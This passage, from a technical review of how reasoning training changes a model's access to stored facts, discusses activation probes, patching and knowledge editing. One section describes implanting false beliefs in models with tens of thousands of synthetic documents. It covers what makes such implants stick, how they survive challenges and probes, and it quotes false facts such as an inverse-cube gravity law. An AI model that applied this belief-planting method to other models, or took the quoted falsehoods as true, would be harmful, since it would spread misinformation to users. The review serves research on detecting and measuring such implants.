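The same caution applies to a result in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and made it go straight to its solution by filling its thinking section with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well as with full thinking while using less than a third of the tokens. On most other sets, it did worse on a single attempt but caught up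 when it had many attempts and only one had to succeed.

Ma and colleagues found that, with a limit of 700 tokens, a model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems when it skipped the thinking section and 28.9% when it didn't. The limit favors skipping, because a model that is still thinking when it reaches the limit has to answer before it has finished. When the model skipped the thinking section, it still wrote out its solution step by step, and on a set of programming problems its output was hardly shorter. The results show that long deliberation is often unnecessary, but not that the model can do without written reasoning.

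Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether gains with thinking off come from reasoning the model could already do with thinking on, in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models by RL with thinking off throughout. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems, while its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Before this training, the same model had scored 74% with thinking on.

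They then multiplied RL's change to the weights by factors of up to three. Accuracy rose to as much as 72%, but stayed below the original 74%. These models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking section, although no section was open. At the largest factor, the marker appeared in 51% of responses, nearly always close to the end, where it would normally come. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 responses with thinking off.

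Undoing the part of the activation change that resembled thinking mode removed 75% of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL mostly reactivated reasoning the model already had. The model gained better access to that reasoning, but comparing scores with thinking off would have made it look as if the model could do more without reasoning.

### What a direct answer can establish

Using direct answers is easiest to justify when the question concerns a single fact. Naming Australia's capital takes one lookup, so a model that has stored the fact is likely to produce it immediately. Balesni and colleagues found that the same models answered every question of this kind correctly and failed every question that combined facts. Had they asked only the combined questions, they might have concluded that the models had not learned the facts.

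This comparison matters when testing the distant implications that a real change in knowledge should produce. Suppose that, after training on corrected traces, a model names Canberra as Australia's capital but can't say directly which city the Australian parliament sits in. The correction may not have reached the related facts, or the model may have all the facts it needs but be unable to combine them in one pass. The second explanation becomes more likely if, when the model can write out its reasoning, it goes from Canberra being the capital to the parliament sitting there.

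A researcher could also set a baseline by asking the model equally difficult two-step questions about capitals it has always known. If it fails those as often as the ones about Canberra, the failures have more to do with the number of steps than with the correction. The baseline has to come from the same model because models differ in how well they answer two-step questions without written reasoning. In tests of 19 models released up to 2025, Balesni and colleagues found a gap between answers with and without written reasoning on two-step questions about real people and works, though the gap may shrink as models get larger. Some of the correct answers could also have been memorized.

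A model can need written reasoning to recall even a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* found that writing out reasoning helped models produce facts they almost never produced when answering directly. A correct direct answer is therefore stronger evidence that a model has stored a fact than an incorrect one is that it hasn't.

A right answer can also mislead, because training may have taught the model only a reply to a particular question, even if the original model couldn't name Canberra. In the two-hop experiments, the test questions about single facts were the same ones the models had seen in training. The models' success at using those facts in new written answers showed that they had learned more than the wording. For a corrected trace, the direct question should use different words from the training text.

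## Comparing a model's internals before and after reasoning training

Direct answers alone can't show whether training added a fact or improved access to one the model already had. To tell these apart, several groups have compared a model's activations before and after it learned to reason, looking at which activations differ and whether those differences matter. The probes described earlier followed only one version of a model through a single trace.

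### Recalling codes by going through a hierarchy

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked whether reasoning models hold more facts than ordinary chat models or are better at retrieving the facts they hold. (This is not the Zhang who trained small networks on two-step questions.) They compared eight pairs of released models, each a chat model and a related reasoning model. One of their tests was MedConceptsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical codes.

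The codes form a hierarchy. In one list of procedures, codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system, 57 covers the bladder, and 57.95 is the replacement of a urinary catheter. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 what 57.95 means and allowed only an answer, it chose a procedure for high pressure in the eye. When another prompt told it to recall the code's structure and assess each option before answering, it wrote that category 57 concerns the bladder and chose catheter replacement.

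The table gives the accuracy of the chat model followed by that of the reasoning model, based on the majority of three attempts.

| Pair | Answer only | Walk through the hierarchy first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% / 77.8% | 71.7% / 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% / 79.4% | 78.5% / 77.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9% / 90.5% | 87.5% / 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% / 48.2% | 46.9% / 50.5% |

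The DeepSeek gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, almost entirely because V3 improved. The prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must already have had the necessary information in its weights.

However, that information may have been quite general. The other options for 57.95 were an eye procedure, a joint operation and a heart biopsy, so a model that knew only that category 57 concerns the bladder could pick the catheter. PopQA, a set of open-ended questions about people, places and works, has no options to eliminate. The same kind of prompt raised V3's score on it from 43.0% to 56.9%, level with R1. In one example, Kimi-K2.5 with thinking off gave a wrong capital for Poni Province. When told to recall relevant facts first, it wrote that the province is in Burkina Faso and then correctly named Gaoua.

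It is less clear that the hierarchy itself made the difference. The reasoning models wrote a private trace even when the prompt asked for only an answer, so the original gap was partly due to whether a model wrote anything before answering. Another prompt asked for an explanation, but only after the answer. Only the hierarchy prompt explicitly told the chat models to work towards an answer, and some other way of thinking first might have helped as much.

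Zhang and colleagues also asked V3 and R1 for the nearest common ancestor of two entries in a hierarchy, and varied the number of steps between the entries. For "softball league" and "mixed martial arts league", the answer is "sports league", one step up from each, or two steps in total. For "cultivated variety" and "psychologist", it is "eukaryote", five steps in total. On patent codes, V3 recalled the paths better at two steps (0.865 against 0.725 for R1, where 1 is perfect), but R1 was ahead from four steps and led by 0.107 at six. This fits the idea that reasoning models are better at long searches through what they know, though there were only 20 questions at each distance.

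### Training on some facts and testing on others

R1 and V3 differ in more than one stage of training, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts it had failed to recall.

The study estimated how common each fact was by counting how often its subject and answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a public collection of training text that may differ from Qwen's own training data. The 731 training questions had a count of zero, and the 208 test questions had a count above 100. The model had answered every question in both sets wrongly three times. The training questions covered directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions covered composers, parents, capitals and so on, so the training data couldn't supply the test answers.

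| Training | Training text | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| SFT on supplied answers | Accepted answers, with no reasoning | 0.96% (2) |
| SFT on a fixed set | The model's own correct responses, sampled once | 2.40% (5) |
| SFT on a refreshed set | The model's own correct responses, sampled anew for each batch | 9.62% (20) |
| RL on fixed attempts | The model's own attempts, sampled once | 3.37% (7) |
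| RL on attempts refreshed each epoch | The same, sampled anew after each pass through the questions | 7.69% (16) |
| RL on fresh attempts | The same, sampled anew before each update | 10.1% (21) |

The starting score is 0% because the researchers kept only questions the model had failed. A few right answers afterward could be luck, and luck may fully explain the two lowest scores. It is a much weaker explanation for 20 or 21. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar contrast, with 7.05% after RL and 0.64% after SFT on supplied answers.

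RL was evidently not essential, since fine-tuning on freshly sampled correct responses did about as well, even though it never pushes the model away from bad responses as RL does. Both methods did much worse with old samples. The difference between the fresh and old sets was 7.21 points (95% interval 3.37 to 11.54). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model improves its access to stored facts by repeatedly trying responses with its current abilities and learning from those that work.

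Of these methods, SFT on the fixed set is closest to ordinary trace fine-tuning, in which developers also collect complete responses once and train the model to reproduce them. The supplied answers contain no reasoning to imitate, and the refreshed set requires new samples throughout training, which a collection of corrected traces usually doesn't have. The fixed set beat the supplied answers by only 1.44 points (interval −0.96 to 3.85), so there may have been no real benefit.

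But the fixed set only loosely resembles a set of corrected traces, because it contains responses that happened to be right, whereas correction repairs wrong ones, including on questions the model always fails. The test also measured recall of facts that were absent from training, so it doesn't show whether a model would remember Canberra after training on traces that name Canberra. The result does suggest that a single batch of corrected traces might do little for the model's access to other facts, and that collecting and correcting new traces after each round might do more.

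The model's better access to its knowledge may still depend on writing out its reasoning. The RL setup allowed responses of up to 10,000 tokens, so the model could have learned to recall related facts in text before answering. The gain doesn't show that it could give the same answers without writing that text first.

### Activations for questions and for statements

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside four versions of Qwen2.5-32B: the base model, which has had only general pretraining, a chat model, a reasoning model, and a distilled model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences about medical codes. Each pair had a question, such as what code 87.15 means, and a statement giving the answer (a contrast radiogram of the sinus). For each sentence, they took the activations at the last token and compared them with the base model's:

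similarity = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖)

Here h is the trained model's activations at one layer and h₀ is the base model's. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The table gives each model's average similarity over all layers and its accuracy on medical codes.

| Version | Similarity, questions | Similarity, statements | Accuracy, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 22.1% |
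| Chat | 0.966 | 0.976 | 37.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 | 48.2% |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 | 37.5% |

In every trained version, activations differed more from the base model's on questions than on statements. The researchers take this as a sign that training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact.

I don't think the measurements show that a change in how the model processes questions improved its access to the codes. In the reasoning model, the difference between questions and statements is 0.011, and both remain close to the base model. Only the distilled model shows a large difference, and it recalled the codes less well than the reasoning model did. If such a change improved access, I would expect the distilled model to have the best recall.

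The statements are also a poor test of stored knowledge, because they contain the answer. A model with no stored knowledge of code 87.15 can process "contrast radiogram of sinus" and produce much the same activations as a model that has learned the code. At the end of a question, the model has to prepare a response, and that preparation will change if the model now begins with a long trace. The difference could therefore come from a new style of answering. A better comparison would use the question alone and check whether the right answer had become easier to decode from the activations.

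The distilled model is also relevant to correction because it learned by ordinary fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of its wrong responses to the hierarchy prompt. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. For example, when asked about code 00.09, it decided that the code meant a kind of therapeutic ultrasound, wrote that it would double-check, then repeated the guess and kept it. In the other 20%, it moved between several options and ended on a wrong one.

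These cases were all failures, so they can't show how often reconsidering helps the model. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with inserted errors, where small models learned to announce a mistake but then repeated it.

### An old direction with a new effect

Similarity scores can't show whether a model uses the activations they compare. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output.

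1. The fine-tuned model wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran the base model over the same traces and saved its activations.
3. They averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average.
4. They added the resulting direction to the activations of each model while it wrote.

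The researchers computed the direction entirely from the base model's activations, but it made words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more common only in the fine-tuned model. A direction computed from the fine-tuned model's activations was similar to the first (0.74 on the scale above) and didn't make the base model backtrack either.

So the base model already represented something that tends to come before a backtrack, and fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it by backtracking. When Ward and colleagues converted the direction into token probabilities, it didn't significantly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it doesn't simply make those words more likely to come next. They also tested other directions, including ones taken from ordinary deductive steps, and the backtracking direction had a far stronger effect.

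It is unknown what the direction represents. It was present through much of the text, and it and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other. The researchers therefore regard it as one part of a larger mechanism in the single model they studied. They also measured its effect by counting words such as "wait", which may not mark a real change of mind.

In this experiment, fine-tuning on reasoning traces changed the model's behavior by connecting it to something the model already represented. This is closer to better access than to new knowledge. But backtracking is a habit that applies to any subject, so the experiment can't rule out that learning a particular fact from corrected traces, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, requires the model to store a new association.

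### The order of internal states

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a much broader change. They argue that reasoning training "globally reorganizes" a model's internal dynamics, meaning how its activations develop from one sentence of a trace to the next.

They saved the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short list of numbers, z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own rule for what comes next:

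z(next sentence) = A × z(this sentence) + b + noise

The values of A and b depend on the current state. A fitting procedure estimates the rules, the most likely state at each sentence, and the chance of moving from each state to every other. The researchers applied this procedure to four pairs of base and reasoning models, using mathematics problems and general exam questions.

| Pair | States in effective use | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
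|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence hardly changed in two of the four pairs. The most consistent result is in the last column, which Harrasse and colleagues take as evidence of more structured transitions. It adds less than it seems to, though. If a model stays in its current state with probability p, and every other move is no more likely than chance, its distance from random switching among K states is

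distance = p − 1/K

This formula reproduces every value in the third column from the first two to within 0.02. The match is approximate because the effective number of states isn't the exact number in each fit. The models therefore use more states or stay in them longer, and the last column is mostly redundant with this.

The added states may also reflect differences in the text, because each model wrote its own traces, and a reasoning model's traces contain checks and fresh starts that a base model's usually lack. The difference in states remained when the researchers used only problems both models had solved, and shuffling the sentences destroyed much of the structure. These controls make it unlikely that the states are an artifact of accuracy or of the fitting method. They don't show whether a base model reading the reasoning model's text would pass through the same states, which is roughly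 the comparison Ward and colleagues made for backtracking.

Harrasse and colleagues report two tests of whether the states matter. In one, they scrambled the state labels, and the fitted rules predicted the activations less well. This tests their description of the model without intervening in the model. In the other, they nudged a base model's activations towards the reasoning model's patterns and report better performance on hard problems that the base model consistently failed. This does intervene in the model, but because the problems were chosen for those failures, any disturbance could only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

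### Whether reuse and reorganization conflict

Ward and colleagues studied where one internal signal came from and concluded that training reuses what the base model has. Harrasse and colleagues studied the order in which a model's states follow one another and concluded that training reorganizes the whole process. These claims are compatible, because a small number of new connections could produce a large change in the sequence of states. For example, if a model starts to respond to a signal the base model already had by going back and trying another method, its traces will contain new stages, and a fit to its activations will probably find more states.

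Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL may strengthen structure that the base model already has. This explanation is close to the idea of reuse, but it can apply only indirectly to three of their four pairs, because the reasoning models in those pairs learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Neither study measured stored facts. A new order of reasoning steps could help a model recall what it already knows, as with the medical codes, without changing its stored facts. The model could also learn new facts at the same time, but neither method would detect them.

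### Shifts under supervised fine-tuning and RL

How far training moves a model's activations may depend on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They trained two with SFT on a larger model's correct responses, using long traces written with thinking on for one copy and shorter solutions written with thinking off for the other. They trained the third with RL, rewarding correct answers.

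The researchers reduced each layer's activations to two numbers, using the two directions in which they varied most, and averaged over layers. The shift is the distance between a model's average position before and after training:

shift = ‖z(after) − z(before)‖

| Training | Shift, math | Shift, non-reasoning tasks | Score, math | Score, non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.7% | 45.7% |
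| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| SFT, short solutions | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8% | 53.2% |

RL moved the activations least and gave the best scores. Huan and colleagues conclude that SFT disrupts a model's general representations and RL preserves them, but this doesn't fit the results well on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. On these tasks, SFT on long traces shifted the activations about as much as RL did (38.2 against 36.9), yet it cut the model's score by more than half while RL raised it. SFT on short solutions caused three times the shift but lowered the score less. The measure uses only two numbers per layer, which leave out most of what a model represents, so it can easily miss the changes that matter.

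The low scores needn't mean that SFT erased knowledge either. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize invented information, SFT on long traces cut the score from 35.7% to 2.3%. These questions normally have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should score far higher than 2.3%. The model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

One of the researchers' examples points the same way. They asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, with a title in double angular brackets. They then looked for words in each response that the base model would have ranked differently. The RL model's response had 14, including "formally" and the brackets. The SFT model's had 158, among them "hmm", "alternatively" and many instances of "wait". It had carried the style of a mathematics trace into an email. (A longer response has more words to count, so the totals exaggerate the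 contrast.)

The copies also differed in the source of their training text as well as the training method, since the SFT copies imitated another model and the RL copy learned from its own attempts. In the recall experiment of Zhang and colleagues, SFT did nearly as well as RL when it used responses freshly generated by the model itself. The larger shift after SFT may therefore come from imitating unfamiliar text. If so, training on the model's own trace with one step corrected should change its activations less than training on a solution fully rewritten by a stronger model. I know of no direct test of this.

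### Carries in addition

When a model adds numbers, researchers can check its activations for one exact piece of information, the carry from one column to the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines whether the activations contain this carry and whether later training makes it easier to read. The experiments used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after SFT and again after DPO and RL. The table shows how often a probe identified the carry into a column, averaged over layers.

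| Where the probe read | Always guessing the commoner value | After SFT | After DPO and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two thirds of the way through the trace | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

The probes decoded the carries with similarly low accuracy before and after reasoning training, and they barely beat guessing in the middle of the trace.

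The researcher then tried to change the carry inside the model to see whether the answer changed to match. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. A second method learned which part of the activations to swap between two problems that differed in one carry. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after SFT and 12.5% after the full training. Activation patching over eight tokens never produced it in 64 attempts. The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than these methods reached, or the model may add by some other procedure, like the parallel pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found. Either way, identical probe results before and after training don't prove that the computation is unchanged.

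Swapping the written traces had a clear effect. On 100 problems, each version of the model received either its own trace or the other version's, then gave an answer.

| Model giving the answer | No trace | Trace from the SFT version | Trace from the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final version | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The later training improved the traces, and both versions gained about equally from the improvement, but both still did best with no trace. On ten problems, both versions could answer correctly without a trace, but the SFT version's trace ended in a wrong answer. When given that trace, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems. The final version repeated it on seven and answered correctly on the other three.

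Correction would help here without adding knowledge, as it would with the misleading traces that Cox and colleagues inserted. The models may have just copied the result from those traces, since a complete trace usually contains it. For errors like these, a correct direct answer before training suggests that the correction adds no fact the model lacked.

This study has no measurements from before SFT, so it compares two stages of training after the model had already learned from many written solutions. It can't show what SFT itself did to the carries.

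### Isolating a corrected step

None of these experiments changed a false step to a true one and kept the rest of the training the same. The released pairs differ in data, method and amount of training. The controlled studies vary the training method or the source of the responses, which still changes thousands of words at once. A difference in activations could come from any of these changes.

The two copies proposed earlier, one trained on traces that name Canberra and the other on the same traces with Melbourne, would narrow this down. A researcher could ask both copies for Australia's capital, with no reasoning trace, and find the layers where their activations first diverge. Copying activations from one to the other would then test whether that difference determines the answer. Both copies come from the same model, so their activations should be similar enough to exchange. If the Melbourne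 copy answered "Canberra" after receiving the other copy's activations at the word "Australia", the training would have changed how the model recalls a fact about Australia before it writes any reasoning.

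## Implanting facts by fine-tuning and testing how deeply they are held

If training on corrected traces changed what a model knows about Australia's capital, the model should use the new fact as it uses any other fact it has learned. Some researchers try to produce this result by training a model to accept a false statement, then testing how far the change extends. Their work shows what trace correction would have to achieve and roughly how much training it might take.

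### Three parts of belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when someone tells it to examine its beliefs or argues against it.
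- Internal representation: the model's activations for the implanted statement resemble its activations for true statements.

They wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Kind of fact | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None, because the training text ends earlier |
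| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event, but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each fact, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of implanting the fact in Llama 3.3 70B.

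- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model receives before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- Weight editing: they broke the description into one-sentence claims and edited these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic document training: a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

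The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens for a single fact, while a collection of corrected traces might mention any one fact only a few times.

### Using the fact and defending it

One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the false fact carried over to other tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response matched the implanted fact or the real one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

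Prompted models and document-trained models both used the implanted facts in such tasks, though less in practical tasks involving egregious facts. The inverse cube law even affected a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. Weight editing did badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

Prompted models often gave up the implanted fact when challenged, whereas document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the fact and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

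Egregiously false facts remained brittle even after document training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so either test alone would have been misleading.

The edited models that Ren and colleagues studied sometimes reasoned their way out of an edit, so it is important to test whether implanted facts survive longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues used document training to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, then made it reason for longer by asking for up to 30 steps, deeper analysis or a simulated working day of thought, or by enforcing an exact number of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the implanted facts. In one trace, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the implanted fact and the true one within a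 trace in at most 10% of cases.

The traces in this test had at most 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning implanted beliefs. A model trained to question them might give them up.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues examined the model's internal representations with a truth probe, which separates true statements from false ones. They trained the probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement it contradicts as false. Most facts passed, apart from the egregious ones, both after document training and with prompting alone.

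A probe for stored knowledge can mislead when the fact is in the prompt. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the prompted models often dropped the fact under pressure, yet their activations looked much like those of models that held it. This is another reason to run the probe with no trace or correction in the prompt.

An adversarial probe is a harder test because it is trained partly on implanted falsehoods labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe flagged most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

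The facts dated after the training cutoff are weak evidence of a deep change because the model had no earlier knowledge of those events to overwrite. Many were also denials of surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so they were already plausible to the model before fine-tuning. The three earlier facts are stronger evidence because they replaced something the model had learned from its training text.

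If the probe flags an implanted fact, that doesn't prove the model rejects it, either. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference. The probe's training data included true implanted facts to reduce this problem, but they may not have removed it.

### What made the documents work

More varied training documents improved results on some tests but not on others. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact as well as the others did, but used it much less in indirect tasks. A correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" may therefore come from training that barely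 affected the model's other knowledge of Australia.

Models typically began to accept a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. For one egregious fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered acceptance from 80% to 50%. Stating the fact clearly and consistently mattered more than making the documents realistic. Models accepted plausible facts even when every document opened with a warning that its contents were false.

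Two experiments with artificial conversations come closer to trace fine-tuning. In one, the researchers trained models on conversations in which the assistant asserted the fact. This implanted the fact as well as training on documents did if the model also learned to predict the user's words, but less well if it learned only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. Trace fine-tuning likewise trains a model on its response but not on the question.

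In the other, a system prompt described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. After training on these conversations, the model no longer asserted the facts once the prompt was removed. The researchers suggest that the training had strengthened role-playing without changing the model's ordinary answers. Corrected traces could have a similar problem. Models often write them with a reference solution in the prompt, and if developers leave that solution in the training examples, the trained model may learn to give the corrected fact only when the prompt supplies it.

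### Facts a model can recall but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on facts presented only as separate questions and answers. The facts came from a biomedical and an academic database, and the models could recall them at most 6% of the time before training. For example, one training question was which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another was which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question combined the two and was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

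The table shows the biomedical results after training on 1,000 facts. The last column gives the results of an intervention on the model's activations.

| Model | Recall of single facts | Chained questions | Chained questions, best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
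| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

Balesni and colleagues found the same kind of failure with invented people and cities. Dai and colleagues call it the "Knowing–Using Gap". The gap was larger for the academic facts, where the models answered only 4.6–8.2% of the chained questions correctly. The number of facts may be part of the problem. When the researchers trained a separate copy for each question, using only the facts behind that question, 30–61% of the copies could answer correctly, though under a more lenient scoring rule.

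Writing out two reasoning steps raised the Qwen models' accuracy, but only to 13.2%, 28.8% and 39.0% in order of model size. Answers without the required label counted as wrong, so some failures may be formatting errors. Balesni and colleagues' models, which had been trained on examples of written reasoning, did much better when they used it. A model that has stored both facts may still need practice at combining them in writing.

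### Self-patching

The intervention in the table is self-patching, a form of activation patching that moves information around inside a single model.

1. The model reads the chained question. The researchers save the activations for the starting entity, here the word "embryo", at one layer.
2. They run the same question again and overwrite the activations for that word at a different layer with the saved ones.
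3. They let the model finish and check its answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied activations come from the same model reading the same question, so they add no outside information. If the answer becomes correct, the model must have held what it needed in a form it couldn't use. Self-patching multiplied accuracy on chained questions by 2.2 to 6.2 across the six models and both databases. Copying activations from early or late layers into the middle of the network helped most. Dai and colleagues conclude that training stored the facts in places the network's multi-step reasoning doesn't draw on.

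These gains are a best case, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and finding that pair requires already knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gave it 1,296 chances per question. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted activations from an unrelated question, which raised this model's accuracy from 11.4% to 18.4%, far short of 54.2%. But the control copied activations only into the same layer they came from, so it had just 36 chances per question and would probably have scored higher with 1,296.

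Some of the gain may also come from extra computation. Moving activations from a late layer back to a middle one sends them through the layers in between again, much as in Zhang and colleagues' looped network. But extra computation can't explain the gains from moving early activations forward, because that skips layers.

Self-patching also shows that, in most runs that eventually learned to answer the chained question, the information was already available when the model first recalled the separate facts. At that point, at least one self-patch produced the right answer in 73% of 26 Llama runs and 63% of 43 Qwen runs. Without patching, the model answered correctly in only 12% and 5% of these runs. Once a model recalls the facts perfectly, the training loss is close to zero, so further training on the same questions does little to spread the information through the network.

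Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that keeps pushing:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

Here h is the starting entity's activations at a middle or late layer, averaged over its tokens, and λ sets the strength of the new term. Training pulls the middle-layer activations towards the late ones, which are held fixed. With no patching at test time, chained accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. For the two smaller Llama models, it rose from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Recall stayed near 98%. Chained accuracy improved in every run, but the best of these models failed more than four fifths of the chained questions.

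### Practice at using a new fact

Another approach is to train the model on the consequences of a fact. An early version, *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), aims to make a model that accepts a statement also accept whatever follows from it. The model writes statements that a seed document implies or contradicts, then trains on the implications. For example, given the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom, it derives that the UK is famous for country music. The model's reasoning supplies the training text, so it may later be able to state the conclusion without repeating the reasoning.

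In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that need a new fact as an intermediate step. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, a training question might ask for the slogan of the company Sterling leads. One copy of the model had a background story about the new fact in its prompt when it answered the questions. A second copy, which usually didn't see the story, learned to imitate those answers.

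The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-step questions about realistic changes, such as new company heads and government officials. The model had to answer without written reasoning, and all fine-tuning used only final answers.

| Training | Reworded questions | Questions that need two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on single-fact questions | 80.2% | 36.5% |
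| Imitation on single-fact questions | 85.3% | 62.5% |
| Imitation on multi-step questions | 94.1% | 71.9% |

Practice on multi-step questions helped, but ordinary fine-tuning on single facts already reached 80.2%, far above Dai and colleagues' results on chained questions. The most likely reason for the higher score is that most of the questions combined one new fact with something the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues also found that models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Questions with several new facts are closer to Dai and colleagues' chained questions, and on these the type of training mattered much more.

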